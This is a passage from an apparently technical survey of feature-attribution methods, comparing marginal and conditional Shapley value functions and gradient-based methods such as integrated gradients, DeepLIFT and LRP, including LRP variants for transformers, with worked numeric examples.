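Even when the average input is a sensible one, the model's output there generally differs from its average output over the data. Suppose f(x) = x², the input is x = 1, and the data are half −1 and half 1. If the baseline is the mean of the data, 0, then f is 0 there and x gets a score of 1 − 0 = 1. If we instead average f over the data, the baseline output is 1 and x gets 1 − 1 = 0. Both scores satisfy completeness. The first is the difference in output between this input and x = 0, a value that never occurs in the data. The second correctly reflects that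 the output is the same for every case in the data. For a linear model the two baselines give the same scores, which is one reason the difference is easy to overlook.

Using a sample of real data as the baseline takes more queries, but the score is then an average of comparisons with each case, which the user can look at individually. This is worth doing when a score is near zero, because positive and negative differences may have cancelled out. In the x² example, both comparisons give zero. But if the model were f = x and the input x = 0, the comparison with −1 would give +1 and the comparison with 1 would give −1. The average would still be zero, even though x makes a difference in both comparisons.

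The analyst also has to choose which cases go into the sample. Comparing a refused applicant with all applicants explains why her score is below average, but a comparison with approved applicants is usually more useful to her because it explains what separates her from approval.

The make-up of the sample can also give different attributions to features that the model treats identically. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, discuss an example from Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. The model adds two independent features, each of which is 1 or 2, and the input is (2, 2). If the first feature is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in only 10%, their attributions are 0.1 and 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the rarer value does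 more to explain why this output differs from the average. Their reply is sound for that question, but someone who wants to know how the model weighs the two features should give both the same baseline value.

### Three definitions of an absent feature

Once the baseline is a set of real cases, the one remaining decision is whether the values that replace absent features have to fit the values of the present ones. Suppose a loan applicant is 19, and "years in work" is absent from the coalition. If a program draws the missing value from all applicants, it will sometimes create a 19-year-old with thirty years of work. It can avoid this by drawing only from other 19-year-olds.

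These are two of the three standard value functions. Here x is the input, S is the coalition, x_S stands for the actual values of the features in S, and E means an average over the data:

| Value function | v(S) | What replaces the absent features |
|---|---|---|
| Single-reference | f(x_S, b) | values from one fixed baseline input, b |
| Marginal | E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ] | values from cases drawn at random, whatever is in S |
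| Conditional | E[ f(X), given X_S = x_S ] | values from cases that match x on the features in S |

The marginal version ignores the dependence between present and absent features but preserves the dependence among absent features, because it draws all their values from the same case. Datta and colleagues' earlier method draws each absent feature's value separately, so it ignores that dependence too.

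Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold", and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold". Papers can disagree about which label fits a method, so it helps to check the formula as well as the name. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites Datta and colleagues as an example of the observational approach, while *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) cites the same work as an example of the interventional one.

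When the features are statistically independent, the marginal and conditional versions agree. Janzing and colleagues show how much they can differ when the features are dependent. Their model is f = x₁. It doesn't use the second feature, X₂, which always equals X₁ in the data. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the input to explain is (1, 1).

| Present | Marginal | Conditional |
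|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| X₁, X₂ | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. With X₂ fixed at 1, the marginal version still draws X₁ from all the data, so the output averages 0.5. The conditional version draws X₁ only from cases where X₂ is 1, and in those cases X₁ is also 1.

In the marginal version, X₁ adds 0.5 whether it joins first or second, and X₂ never adds anything, so the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0. In the conditional version, whichever feature joins first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25. X₂ therefore receives half the credit even though the model f never uses it. Shapley's null-player axiom still holds, because adding X₂ first changes the value of the conditional value function.

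In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out that Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional value function, but KernelSHAP estimates the marginal one, assuming that the features are independent. On the duplicated feature, the definition gives 0.25 and 0.25 while KernelSHAP gives 0.5 and 0, and taking more samples won't remove the difference.

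TreeSHAP's older mode, which uses the trees' splits to fill in absent features, is harder to classify as marginal or conditional. Kumar and colleagues class it as conditional, though they note that it can't give a nonzero score to a feature missing from the trees. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested TreeSHAP on a small dataset where they could compute marginal and conditional values directly, and its scores roughly followed the marginal ones.

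### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues think the marginal version is correct and that KernelSHAP's approximation is better than the definition it was meant to approximate. Observing that X₂ is 1 tells us something about X₁, but entering a 1 in the model's X₂ field doesn't change X₁. They argue that an explanation of a model should measure the effect of setting inputs in this way, because the inputs cause the output. Doing so also requires no knowledge of how the features affect one another in the world, since a program can set any field to any value.

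Sundararajan and Najmi also hold that a feature that can never change the output should score zero, a requirement they call Dummy. The marginal version always meets it.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, in which marginal scores came much closer to the true contributions than conditional ones did. These experiments add little to the argument, because the researchers took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model.

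Chen and colleagues tested the marginal and conditional versions on a model trained on peer-to-peer loans to predict who would default. They ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values, then set the features to their averages one at a time in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, this test favours the marginal version too, because in a linear model, resetting the feature with the largest marginal score changes the output most. But the test does reflect a real need, since an applicant who wants a different decision has to know which entries on the form affect it, and the conditional ranking can point her to entries that don't.

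#### Unrealistic inputs

The main objection to the marginal version is that it relies on the model's behaviour on inputs that could never occur. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose third column is the product of the first two. Fixing the first two columns and redrawing the third from its marginal distribution almost always breaks this relationship. The training data contained no such inputs, so the model's outputs on them may be unreliable, but they still count towards the explanation.

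Frye and colleagues tested the marginal and conditional versions on synthetic data where they knew the right answer. Each data point had 20 features, normally all near 0 or all near 1. In one point out of a hundred, the first five features took the opposite value from the rest. They trained a detector that found these outliers with perfect accuracy, then checked whether the five odd features got the five highest scores. The marginal version failed for a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise and for two-thirds when the data had more. The conditional version failed far less often.

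The splicing caused this. Fixing a few normal features near 1 and filling in the rest from a random case often produces a mixture of zeros and ones, which the detector correctly flags as an outlier. Normal features therefore get credit for outliers that the explanation method created.

A developer can also exploit these inputs. Kumar and colleagues report that Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial ones KernelSHAP generates, so that the explanation makes them look fair. Frye and colleagues got a similar result by retraining an income model to stop responding to sex. The new model made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5% of the data, but its marginal score for sex was zero. The two models had similar conditional scores.

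With the duplicated feature, for example, f = x₁ and a second model, g = x₂, give the same output on every case that can occur. The marginal version gives f scores of 0.5 and 0 and g scores of 0 and 0.5, while the conditional version gives both models 0.25 and 0.25. So you can't tell from conditional scores which column a model uses. You can tell from marginal scores, but they don't show that using the other column would have given the same output.

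An auditor can't conclude from a marginal score of zero for sex that a model treats men and women alike, because other columns may carry the same information. Sex can also get a conditional score above zero when the model uses neither sex nor a column chosen as a substitute for it. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from four features. Body mass index wasn't one of them, but it still got a conditional score because it is correlated with waist size and the other features. They suggest that such scores could help detect hidden bias, but add that simply checking correlations would also find stand-in variables.

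#### What the conditional version costs

Conditional scores depend on which columns the analyst includes. Kumar and colleagues prove this for any redundant feature. In the duplicated example, if we add a third copy, X₃, that the model also ignores, the credit of 0.5 splits three ways and X₁ drops from 0.25 to 0.17, even though the model and its predictions haven't changed. Two auditors with different lists of columns could therefore publish different scores for the same decision.

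Conditional Shapley values are also hard to compute. When features are real-valued or numerous, few cases in the data match the input exactly, so the analyst has to model the absent features given the present ones, separately for every coalition. Frye and colleagues propose either training a generative model to fill in the absent features or training a network to predict the value function directly. Chau, Hu and colleagues (2021) warn in *RKHS-SHAP* that this kind of training can be harder than training the original model, and cite evidence that learned fill-ins can fall outside the real data. In that case, the conditional version still evaluates the model on unrealistic inputs, which it was meant to avoid, and adds a second model's errors.

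The effort is easier to justify when the goal is to learn about the data rather than the model. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and trained a Lasso regression, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional scores identified more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they also gave credit to correlated genes that the regression had left out. This is useful to a biologist choosing which genes to test next.

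But Chen and colleagues recovered the genes about as well with ordinary marginal scores by using an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

#### Using knowledge of causes

A third group of methods uses knowledge of how the features affect one another. Earlier work by Frye and colleagues, which Kumar and colleagues discuss, keeps the conditional value function but counts only orders in which causes join before their effects. In the duplicated example, if X₁ causes X₂, then X₁ joins first and gets the full 0.5. If X₂ causes X₁, then X₂ gets the full 0.5 and X₁, the only feature the model reads, gets nothing. That result may reasonably describe where the outcome comes from in the world, but it no longer describes the model.

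*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps all the orders but changes the value function to account for how intervening to set the present features in the real world would affect the others. If a common cause makes X₁ and X₂ equal, setting X₂ does not change X₁, and the scores match the marginal ones, 0.5 and 0. If X₂ causes X₁, setting X₂ also changes X₁, and the scores are 0.25 each. Both methods require causal knowledge that analysts often lack, and Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior assumptions a significant limitation.

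#### Which to choose

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional versions a "catch-22" and take it as evidence that Shapley values don't suit the general task of explaining models. Chen and colleagues think the right choice depends on whether the explanation should be "true to the model" (marginal) or "true to the data" (conditional).

Chen and colleagues make the stronger case, because the two versions give correct answers to different questions. The loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model, while the biologist wants to know about the disease. But their slogan overstates what the marginal version provides. When features are strongly correlated, that version is true to the model on a mixture of real and impossible inputs, and a user usually cares only about the real ones.

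Grouping features can remove much of the conflict. If X₁ and X₂ form a single player, the pair gets 0.5 in either version. If the analyst groups features so that each group is roughly independent of the others, the two value functions nearly agree and the impossible inputs mostly disappear. The explanation then can't divide the credit within a group, which is where the two versions disagreed.

For text, there is rarely a usable sample of alternatives for each word, so most explanations delete the absent words or replace them with a placeholder, which is close to the single-reference version. Deletion leaves ungrammatical fragments, and Delaunay notes that a placeholder such as "[MASK]" does not appear in the training data of ordinary text-generating models. Both methods can produce input unlike the text the model was trained on, which also complicates tests that evaluate an explanation by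 deleting words.

### When an irrelevant feature gets the top score

A different criticism applies even when all the features are independent, so that the marginal and conditional versions coincide. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. Under this definition, an explanation is a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. If those features keep their values, the output stays the same whatever values the others take, and removing any feature from the set would break this guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

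One of their examples has four yes-or-no features. The model outputs 1 if x₄ is 1 and exactly two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1, and 0 otherwise. The input is (1, 1, 1, 1), so the output is 0. Fixing x₁, x₂ and x₃ at 1 guarantees this output whatever x₄ is, but fixing fewer of them doesn't, even if x₄ is also fixed at 1. The first three features are therefore relevant and x₄ is irrelevant. Yet with every input equally likely, x₄ has the largest Shapley value, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the other three.

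When x₄ joins an empty coalition, the average output doubles from 3/16 to 3/8, because the output can be 1 only if x₄ is 1. x₄ adds 1/4 if one or two of the other features are already present, and nothing if all three are. Its Shapley value is the average of 3/16, 1/4, 1/4 and 0, which is 11/64, or about 0.17. Changing the baseline to (0, 0, 0, 0) doesn't fix the ranking, because x₄ then gets 0.25 and the others about −0.08 each.

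A relevant feature can also have a Shapley value of zero. In another of their examples, x₃ decides whether the model copies x₁ or x₂. At the input (1, 1, 1), x₃ is relevant because fixing x₂ and x₃ guarantees the output, but its effects in different coalitions cancel, so its Shapley value is zero.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that for any number of features from four upwards, there is a function and an input for which an irrelevant feature has the largest score. Shapley values therefore can't be guaranteed to rank relevant features above irrelevant ones. The proof gives much less information about how often the ranking fails. For six features, the paper's lower bound guarantees that an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in at least 2,047 of about 18 billion billion possible functions. Huang and Marques-Silva describe their bounds as loose, so the true number may be far higher.

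How serious the criticism is depends on what the reader takes a score to mean. The 0.17 correctly measures how much knowing x₄ raises the expected output, averaged over what else is known, and its positive sign shows that x₄ counted against the output of 0. But it doesn't show which features determined the output. Many users read a high score as "this feature was needed for the decision", which is wrong for x₄.

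Shapley's formula accepts any value function, so one repair is to choose a function based on whether features guarantee the prediction instead of on average outputs. The companion paper, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), defines a suitable function, though for a different purpose. Its value is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. Adding an irrelevant feature to S never changes the value, so that feature is a null player and must score zero. Adding a relevant feature raises the value for at least one coalition and never lowers it, so its score is always positive. In the four-feature example, x₁, x₂ and x₃ score 1/3 each and x₄ scores zero.

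Huang and Marques-Silva later adopted this kind of repair. In *On Correcting SHAP Scores*, a 2024 paper with Létoffé, they traced the misleading scores to the value function and proposed several replacements, some of which provably avoid the problem.

Changing the value function in this way has two drawbacks. First, checking a guarantee means ruling out every possible exception, and the companion paper argues that any Shapley-style score that respects relevance is likely to be slow to compute, even for some restricted classes of model where ordinary Shapley values are fast. Second, the scores lose information. They are never negative, so they can't show that a feature counted against the prediction, and they don't distinguish a set of features that makes the prediction 99.9% certain from one that has no bearing on it.

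## Tracing a prediction back through the network

KernelSHAP can need thousands of queries to explain one prediction, while white-box methods usually need only a few passes through the network, however many features the input has. A forward pass computes the output and stores every neuron's activation. A backward pass then works from the output towards the input, turning the scores for each layer's outputs into scores for its inputs. Training already uses a backward pass to compute gradients, so standard software can handle most of the computation.

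The methods differ in what they pass back at each step. Most examples below use the function that networks A and B both compute, max(0, x₁ − 1 − x₂) for non-negative inputs. The input is (3, 1), where the output is 1, and the baseline is (0, 0), where the output is 0.

### Gradient × input

A gradient is not yet an attribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the predicted $115,000. Gradient × input gives this second kind of answer by multiplying each gradient by the feature's value:

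attributionᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

This is exact for a linear model with a baseline of zero. In other models, the gradient describes the function only near the input. Our function has gradients of 1 and −1 at (3, 1), so the scores are 3 and −1. They sum to 2, although the output rose by only 1. The sum is too large because gradient × input applies the slope at (3, 1) to the whole path from the baseline, but the output stayed flat for the first half.

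The gradient can also miss a feature whose effect has levelled off, as in Shrikumar and colleagues' example. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which stops rising at x = 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x scores zero, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

### Integrated gradients and the Aumann–Shapley value

IG replaces the gradient at the input with the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline b to the input x:

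IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt

Here t is the fraction of the line covered. On the way to (3, 1), the point at t is (3t, t) and the output there is max(0, 2t − 1). Both gradients are zero until t = 1/2, then 1 for the first input and −1 for the second, so they average 1/2 and −1/2. Multiplying these averages by the input changes of 3 and 1 gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to 1.

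A program replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. With five points, at t = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, three fall in the sloping part, so the scores come out as 1.8 and −0.6. These sum to 1.2 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking this total and adding points if it is wrong. Their translation model needed 100 to 1,000 points. This check can reveal a bad estimate, which it cannot do for KernelSHAP.

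The Shapley value also follows paths from the baseline to the input, but it changes one feature at a time. If x₁ changes first, it adds 2 and then x₂ subtracts 1. If x₂ changes first, it adds nothing and then x₁ adds 1. Averaged over the two orders, x₁ gets 1.5 and x₂ gets −0.5, the same as with IG.

The Aumann–Shapley value adapts this idea to quantities that vary continuously. Economists use it to divide the cost of a project among participants who each demand some amount of it. The demands grow in proportion, and at every stage each participant pays the marginal cost of the increase in their own demand. If we treat the model's output as the cost and each feature's change from the baseline as a demand, this rule becomes the IG formula.

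IG and the Shapley value can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is smaller than x₂, so IG gives x₁ the full 1 and x₂ nothing. The Shapley value gives each of them 1/2, because neither feature can raise the minimum without the other.

Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives symmetric features equal scores when their values and baselines are equal. They acknowledge that the result doesn't cover averages over several paths, which include the Shapley value. So the theorem is a good reason to prefer the straight line to other single paths, but not to prefer IG to Shapley values.

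### DeepLIFT's Rescale rule

DeepLIFT approximates this average in a single backward pass. It runs the network once on the baseline and once on the input, then compares the activations. In the formula below, zᵢⱼ is neuron i's activation times the weight of its connection to neuron j, and zⱼ is the total input to neuron j. A superscript 0 marks the value at the baseline. The output starts with a score of f(x) − f(b), and each layer's scores R come from those of the layer above:

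Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ (zᵢⱼ − zᵢⱼ⁰) / (zⱼ − zⱼ⁰) ] × Rⱼ

Each neuron's score is therefore divided among its inputs in proportion to how much each one changed. Any constant the neuron adds is the same in both runs, so it cancels and gets no share.

For one layer, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same scores as integrated gradients (IG). *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves this and describes the rule as IG applied layer by layer. Over several layers the two can differ, because DeepLIFT multiplies the layers' average slopes together, while IG averages the product of the slopes.

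DeepLIFT and IG give x₁ different scores in Network B. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the neuron on x₁'s branch is off for the first third, so its average slope is 2/3. The last neuron's input and output both go from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT assigns it a slope of 1 and gives x₁ a score of 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2. But the last neuron's input falls below zero before it rises, so both neurons are on together only for the second half of the line. Their combined slope therefore averages 1/2, and IG gives x₁ a score of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5.

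Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT and IG usually agreed closely on image classifiers and simple text classifiers. DeepLIFT takes much less computation, so it can be a reasonable substitute for IG in networks like these.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP passes back the output itself, with no explicit baseline. The basic rule, LRP-0, divides each neuron's relevance in proportion to what its inputs contribute:

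Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

The total zⱼ includes the neuron's bias, the constant it adds to its inputs. In network A, the last neuron adds 3 from x₁, −1 from x₂ and a bias of −1, for a total of 1. The output's relevance is also 1, so x₁ gets 3, x₂ gets −1 and the bias absorbs −1.

The inputs' scores sum to 2, and adding the bias's share brings the total to 1. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) explain in *AttnLRP* that Bach and colleagues preserve conservation by treating each bias as an extra neuron that is always on. A heatmap of the inputs leaves this neuron out. Someone testing an LRP program can set all the biases to zero and check that the inputs' scores sum to the prediction, as they should under the basic rule.

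#### The ε and αβ rules

LRP-0 becomes unstable when large contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 100 and −99 to a neuron with a relevance of 1, they receive 100 and −99. The ε rule adds a small number to the denominator, with the same sign as zⱼ:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

With ε = 1, the two inputs get 50 and −49.5. These values are smaller in magnitude but sum to only 0.5, so half the relevance is lost. Many programs use a tiny ε that prevents division by zero and otherwise gives almost the same result as LRP-0.

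The αβ rule, also from Bach and colleagues, handles positive and negative contributions separately. In the usual modern notation it is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ α·zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ − β·zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻ ] × Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

where zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are the totals of the positive and negative contributions, including the bias. If α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions receive relevance. On network A this gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, although x₂ lowers the output. If α = 2 and β = 1, the scores are 2 and −0.5.

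Heatmaps made with α = 1 and β = 0 look cleaner because they leave out evidence against the prediction. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) describes the γ rule, a compromise that multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ. For non-negative activations, a small γ gives nearly the same result as LRP-0, and a very large γ approaches the result for α = 1 and β = 0.

Practitioners often use different rules in different layers. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, note that the ε rule works well for language, while other rules suit the convolutional layers of image networks better. Software implementations involve further choices, such as how to divide relevance between the terms of an addition. Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing it in proportion to the terms' absolute size, so if 3 + (−1) has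 a relevance of 2, the terms get 1.5 and 0.5, whereas the ε rule gives them about 3 and −1. A paper that uses LRP therefore has to give the rule for each type of layer to identify its method.

#### Why LRP-0 equals gradient × input

On a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives exactly the same scores as gradient × input, although it looks quite different from a gradient. The proof works backwards from the output. Suppose a neuron j has relevance Rⱼ = aⱼ × gⱼ, where aⱼ is its activation and gⱼ is the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. This is true of the output neuron, because its relevance is its activation and its gradient is 1.

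LRP-0 gives neuron i, in the layer below, the share

(aᵢ·wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × aⱼ × gⱼ = aᵢ × wᵢⱼ × (aⱼ / zⱼ) × gⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the weight connecting i to j. If neuron j is on, its activation equals its total input, so aⱼ/zⱼ = 1. If it is off, aⱼ/zⱼ = 0. These are also the two slopes of a ReLU. Adding up the shares therefore gives aᵢ times the ordinary gradient at neuron i, and the same argument applies at the next layer down.

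Ancona and colleagues extend this into a common description of the three methods. All of them run a backward pass like the one that computes gradients, but they use different slopes at each nonlinear step f:

- **Gradient × input:** the actual slope, f′(z)
- **LRP-0:** the output divided by the input, f(z)/z
- **DeepLIFT:** the change in output divided by the change in input, (f(z) − f(z⁰))/(z − z⁰)

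With a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, LRP's slope can be much too large. At z = 0.01 the sigmoid's output is about 0.5, so f(z)/z is about 50, while the actual slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to give meaningful attributions on networks with sigmoids.

On ReLU networks, LRP-0 has the same weaknesses as gradient × input. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, it assigns no relevance to x and the full relevance of 1 to the output's bias. LRP-0 has this problem when biases receive a share of the relevance, although Sundararajan and colleagues write that LRP avoids it by taking large steps in place of local slopes. To get a different result from gradient × input on such a network, a user has to choose another rule, such as αβ, or handle biases differently.

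### One function, two networks

Under the αβ rule, a ReLU applied directly to an input passes its relevance back to that input unchanged.

| Method | Network A: x₁, x₂ | Network B: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Gradient × input | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| LRP-0, biases take a share | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
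| LRP-0, biases take no share | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP-αβ with α = 2, β = 1 | 2, −0.5 | 4, −1 |

The earlier comparison of the two networks used a version of LRP that assigns no relevance to biases. That version matches DeepLIFT here because every neuron is zero at the baseline. When biases do receive relevance, LRP-0 gives (3, −1) for both networks. In network B, x₁'s branch has a relevance of 2, which LRP-0 divides into 3 for x₁ and −1 for the bias.

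Whether LRP is implementation invariant depends on the rule. LRP-0 with bias shares equals gradient × input on every ReLU network, and gradients depend only on the function, so this rule is invariant on these networks. The example therefore doesn't count against the survey by Sarpong and Commey on this rule. The αβ rule isn't invariant, as the last row shows. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* classes LRP as lacking implementation invariance without distinguishing between rules.

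LRP-0 gives the same scores for both networks, but this invariance doesn't make the scores a better account of the change from the baseline. They sum to 2 in each network, although the output changed by 1.

### DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP

DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP use backward passes to approximate Shapley values. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over a set of background examples, so 100 examples take roughly 100 forward and backward passes. KernelSHAP with 1,024 coalitions and the same examples needs about a thousand times as many model evaluations.

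DeepSHAP computes Shapley values for small parts of the network, where they are easy to find, and chains them together. In a linear layer, an input's Shapley value is its weight times its change. A ReLU has only one input, which gets the whole change in output. But chaining exact values for the parts doesn't generally give the exact value for the whole network.

Sarpong and Commey write that DeepSHAP is exact for "the composition of linear and ReLU layers with a single fixed baseline". Network B is a counterexample, since it contains only linear and ReLU layers, but its DeepSHAP scores with the baseline (0, 0) are (2, −1), which differ from its Shapley values.

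DeepLIFT scores can differ from Shapley values even for a single neuron. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the neuron's total input rises from −1 to 3 and its output from 0 to 3. DeepLIFT therefore multiplies the change in each input by 3/4, giving scores of 2.25 for x₁ and 0.75 for x₂. For the Shapley values, x₁ adds 2 if it changes first and 3 if it changes second, while x₂ adds 0 or 1, so the averages are 2.5 and 0.5. DeepSHAP is exact for linear models, and for ReLU networks when none of the coalitions switches a neuron on or off, but a user can't assume that this condition holds for a real network.

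GradientSHAP estimates its average of IG scores by sampling. It repeatedly draws a random background example b and a random point on the line from b to the input, then averages

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

over the draws. With our function and the single baseline (0, 0), each draw gives (3, −1) if the point falls in the second half of the line and (0, 0) otherwise. The average approaches (1.5, −0.5), but with 20 draws x₁'s score typically misses by about 0.3.

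Sarpong and Commey call GradientSHAP's result an estimate of the expected Shapley value, which is true only in the Aumann–Shapley sense. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, GradientSHAP gives attributions of (1, 0) no matter how many samples it draws, while KernelSHAP gives (0.5, 0.5).

### The trouble with products

Modern networks do more than add inputs and pass them through a ReLU. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also multiply activations together. Their attention layers compute three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The product of one token's query and another's key gives a score, or logit. A function called softmax turns these logits into weights that sum to 1. The layer then multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results.

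Backward methods tend to count products more than once. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of x₁·x₂·x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. Gradient × input gives each factor 24, for a total of 72. DeepLIFT has the same problem if it uses ordinary gradients at products. Ancona and colleagues show this with ReLU(x₁ − 1)·ReLU(x₂). At (3, 1), the output is 2, but each input gets a score of 2. In their tests, this version of DeepLIFT also gave poor results on a recurrent network that multiplies activations.

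AttnLRP, the version of LRP that Achtibat and colleagues designed for transformers, splits a product's relevance equally between its two factors. With a baseline of zero, this equals the Shapley value for a product of two factors. But three factors require two multiplications, and the result depends on which comes first. If the network computes (x₁·x₂)·x₃, then x₃ gets half of the relevance and x₁ and x₂ get a quarter each. If it computes x₁·(x₂·x₃), then x₁ gets half.

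| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Shapley values and IG | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| AttnLRP on (x₁·x₂)·x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AttnLRP on x₁·(x₂·x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The LOO and Shapley rows use a baseline of zero. Removing any factor reduces the output to zero, so LOO gives each one 24. The Shapley value is 8 because only the last factor added changes the output, and each factor is last in a third of the orders.

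As in DeepSHAP, this happens because each step is exact but chaining the steps together does not give an exact result. Treating all three factors as one step and dividing the relevance equally among them would give each factor 8. You et al. suggest something similar for transformers, applying LRP to larger blocks of the attention layer at once, but leave the method for future work.

### LRP in transformers

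#### Fixing the attention weights

The simplest way to handle attention is to treat its weights as constants. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) found that existing explanation methods can badly violate conservation in transformers. To address this, it detaches parts of the calculation, leaving the forward pass unchanged but stopping the backward pass from entering those parts. This approach, which later papers call CP-LRP, holds fixed the attention weights and the standard deviations that the network uses to rescale its activations.

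Once the weights are constants, an attention layer is a weighted sum of values, and ordinary LRP rules apply. All the relevance goes to the values and none to the queries or keys. A token can therefore get credit for the information it supplies but not for directing attention towards another token. Suppose the main effect of the word "capital" in a question is to make the model attend to "Paris" elsewhere in the prompt. CP-LRP would credit "Paris" at that layer and leave out the effect of "capital" on the attention weight.

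#### Passing relevance through the softmax

AttnLRP is designed to include this effect. It first divides the attention layer's relevance among the terms of the weighted sum, then splits each term's share equally between the attention weight and the value. It passes the weight's half back through the softmax to the logits, then splits it equally between the queries and keys.

For a logit zᵢ with attention weight sᵢ, the softmax rule is

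R(zᵢ) = zᵢ × [ R(sᵢ) − sᵢ × Σⱼ R(sⱼ) ]

Arras and colleagues prove that this is gradient × input applied to the softmax. They also point out that it doesn't conserve relevance. Suppose two tokens have logits of 1.1 and 0, which give them attention weights of about 3/4 and 1/4. If the first weight has a relevance of 4 and the second has none, the first logit receives 1.1 × (4 − 3/4 × 4), or 1.1, and the second receives 0, so about 2.9 of the original 4 is lost. Arras and colleagues justify the loss by noting that the softmax produces positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output behaves like a bias.

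They also show how to implement AttnLRP by slightly modifying gradient × input. Halving the gradient at every product reproduces the equal split, and the softmax needs no change. On BERT and Llama models, this version ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

#### Including position

Transformers also need information about word order, which some get by adding a position vector to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) note that earlier versions of LRP score the embeddings but leave out the relevance that belongs to the positions, which violates conservation. Their correction divides relevance between the two in proportion to how much each contributes. If the embedding contributes 3 to an activation and the position contributes 1, the position gets a quarter of the relevance.

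Many newer models, including Llama, encode position by rotating the queries and keys in every layer. For these models, Bakish and colleagues pass half the relevance of each rotated query and key to the rotation itself. They then add up each token's word and position relevance over all the layers, keeping only the positive parts. As a result, the final scores no longer sum to the prediction and can't show that a token counted against it, so they are best used as a ranking.

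They tested the scores on a Llama 2 model trained to classify film reviews, by restoring tokens in order of relevance and recording how quickly the prediction returned. The combined scores reached 0.796 on a measure where higher is better, compared with 0.779 for AttnLRP and 0.771 for scores based on position alone. The improvement is small, but the position-only result suggests that AttnLRP leaves out a substantial signal.

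### AttnLRP against CP-LRP

#### Agreement with leave-one-out

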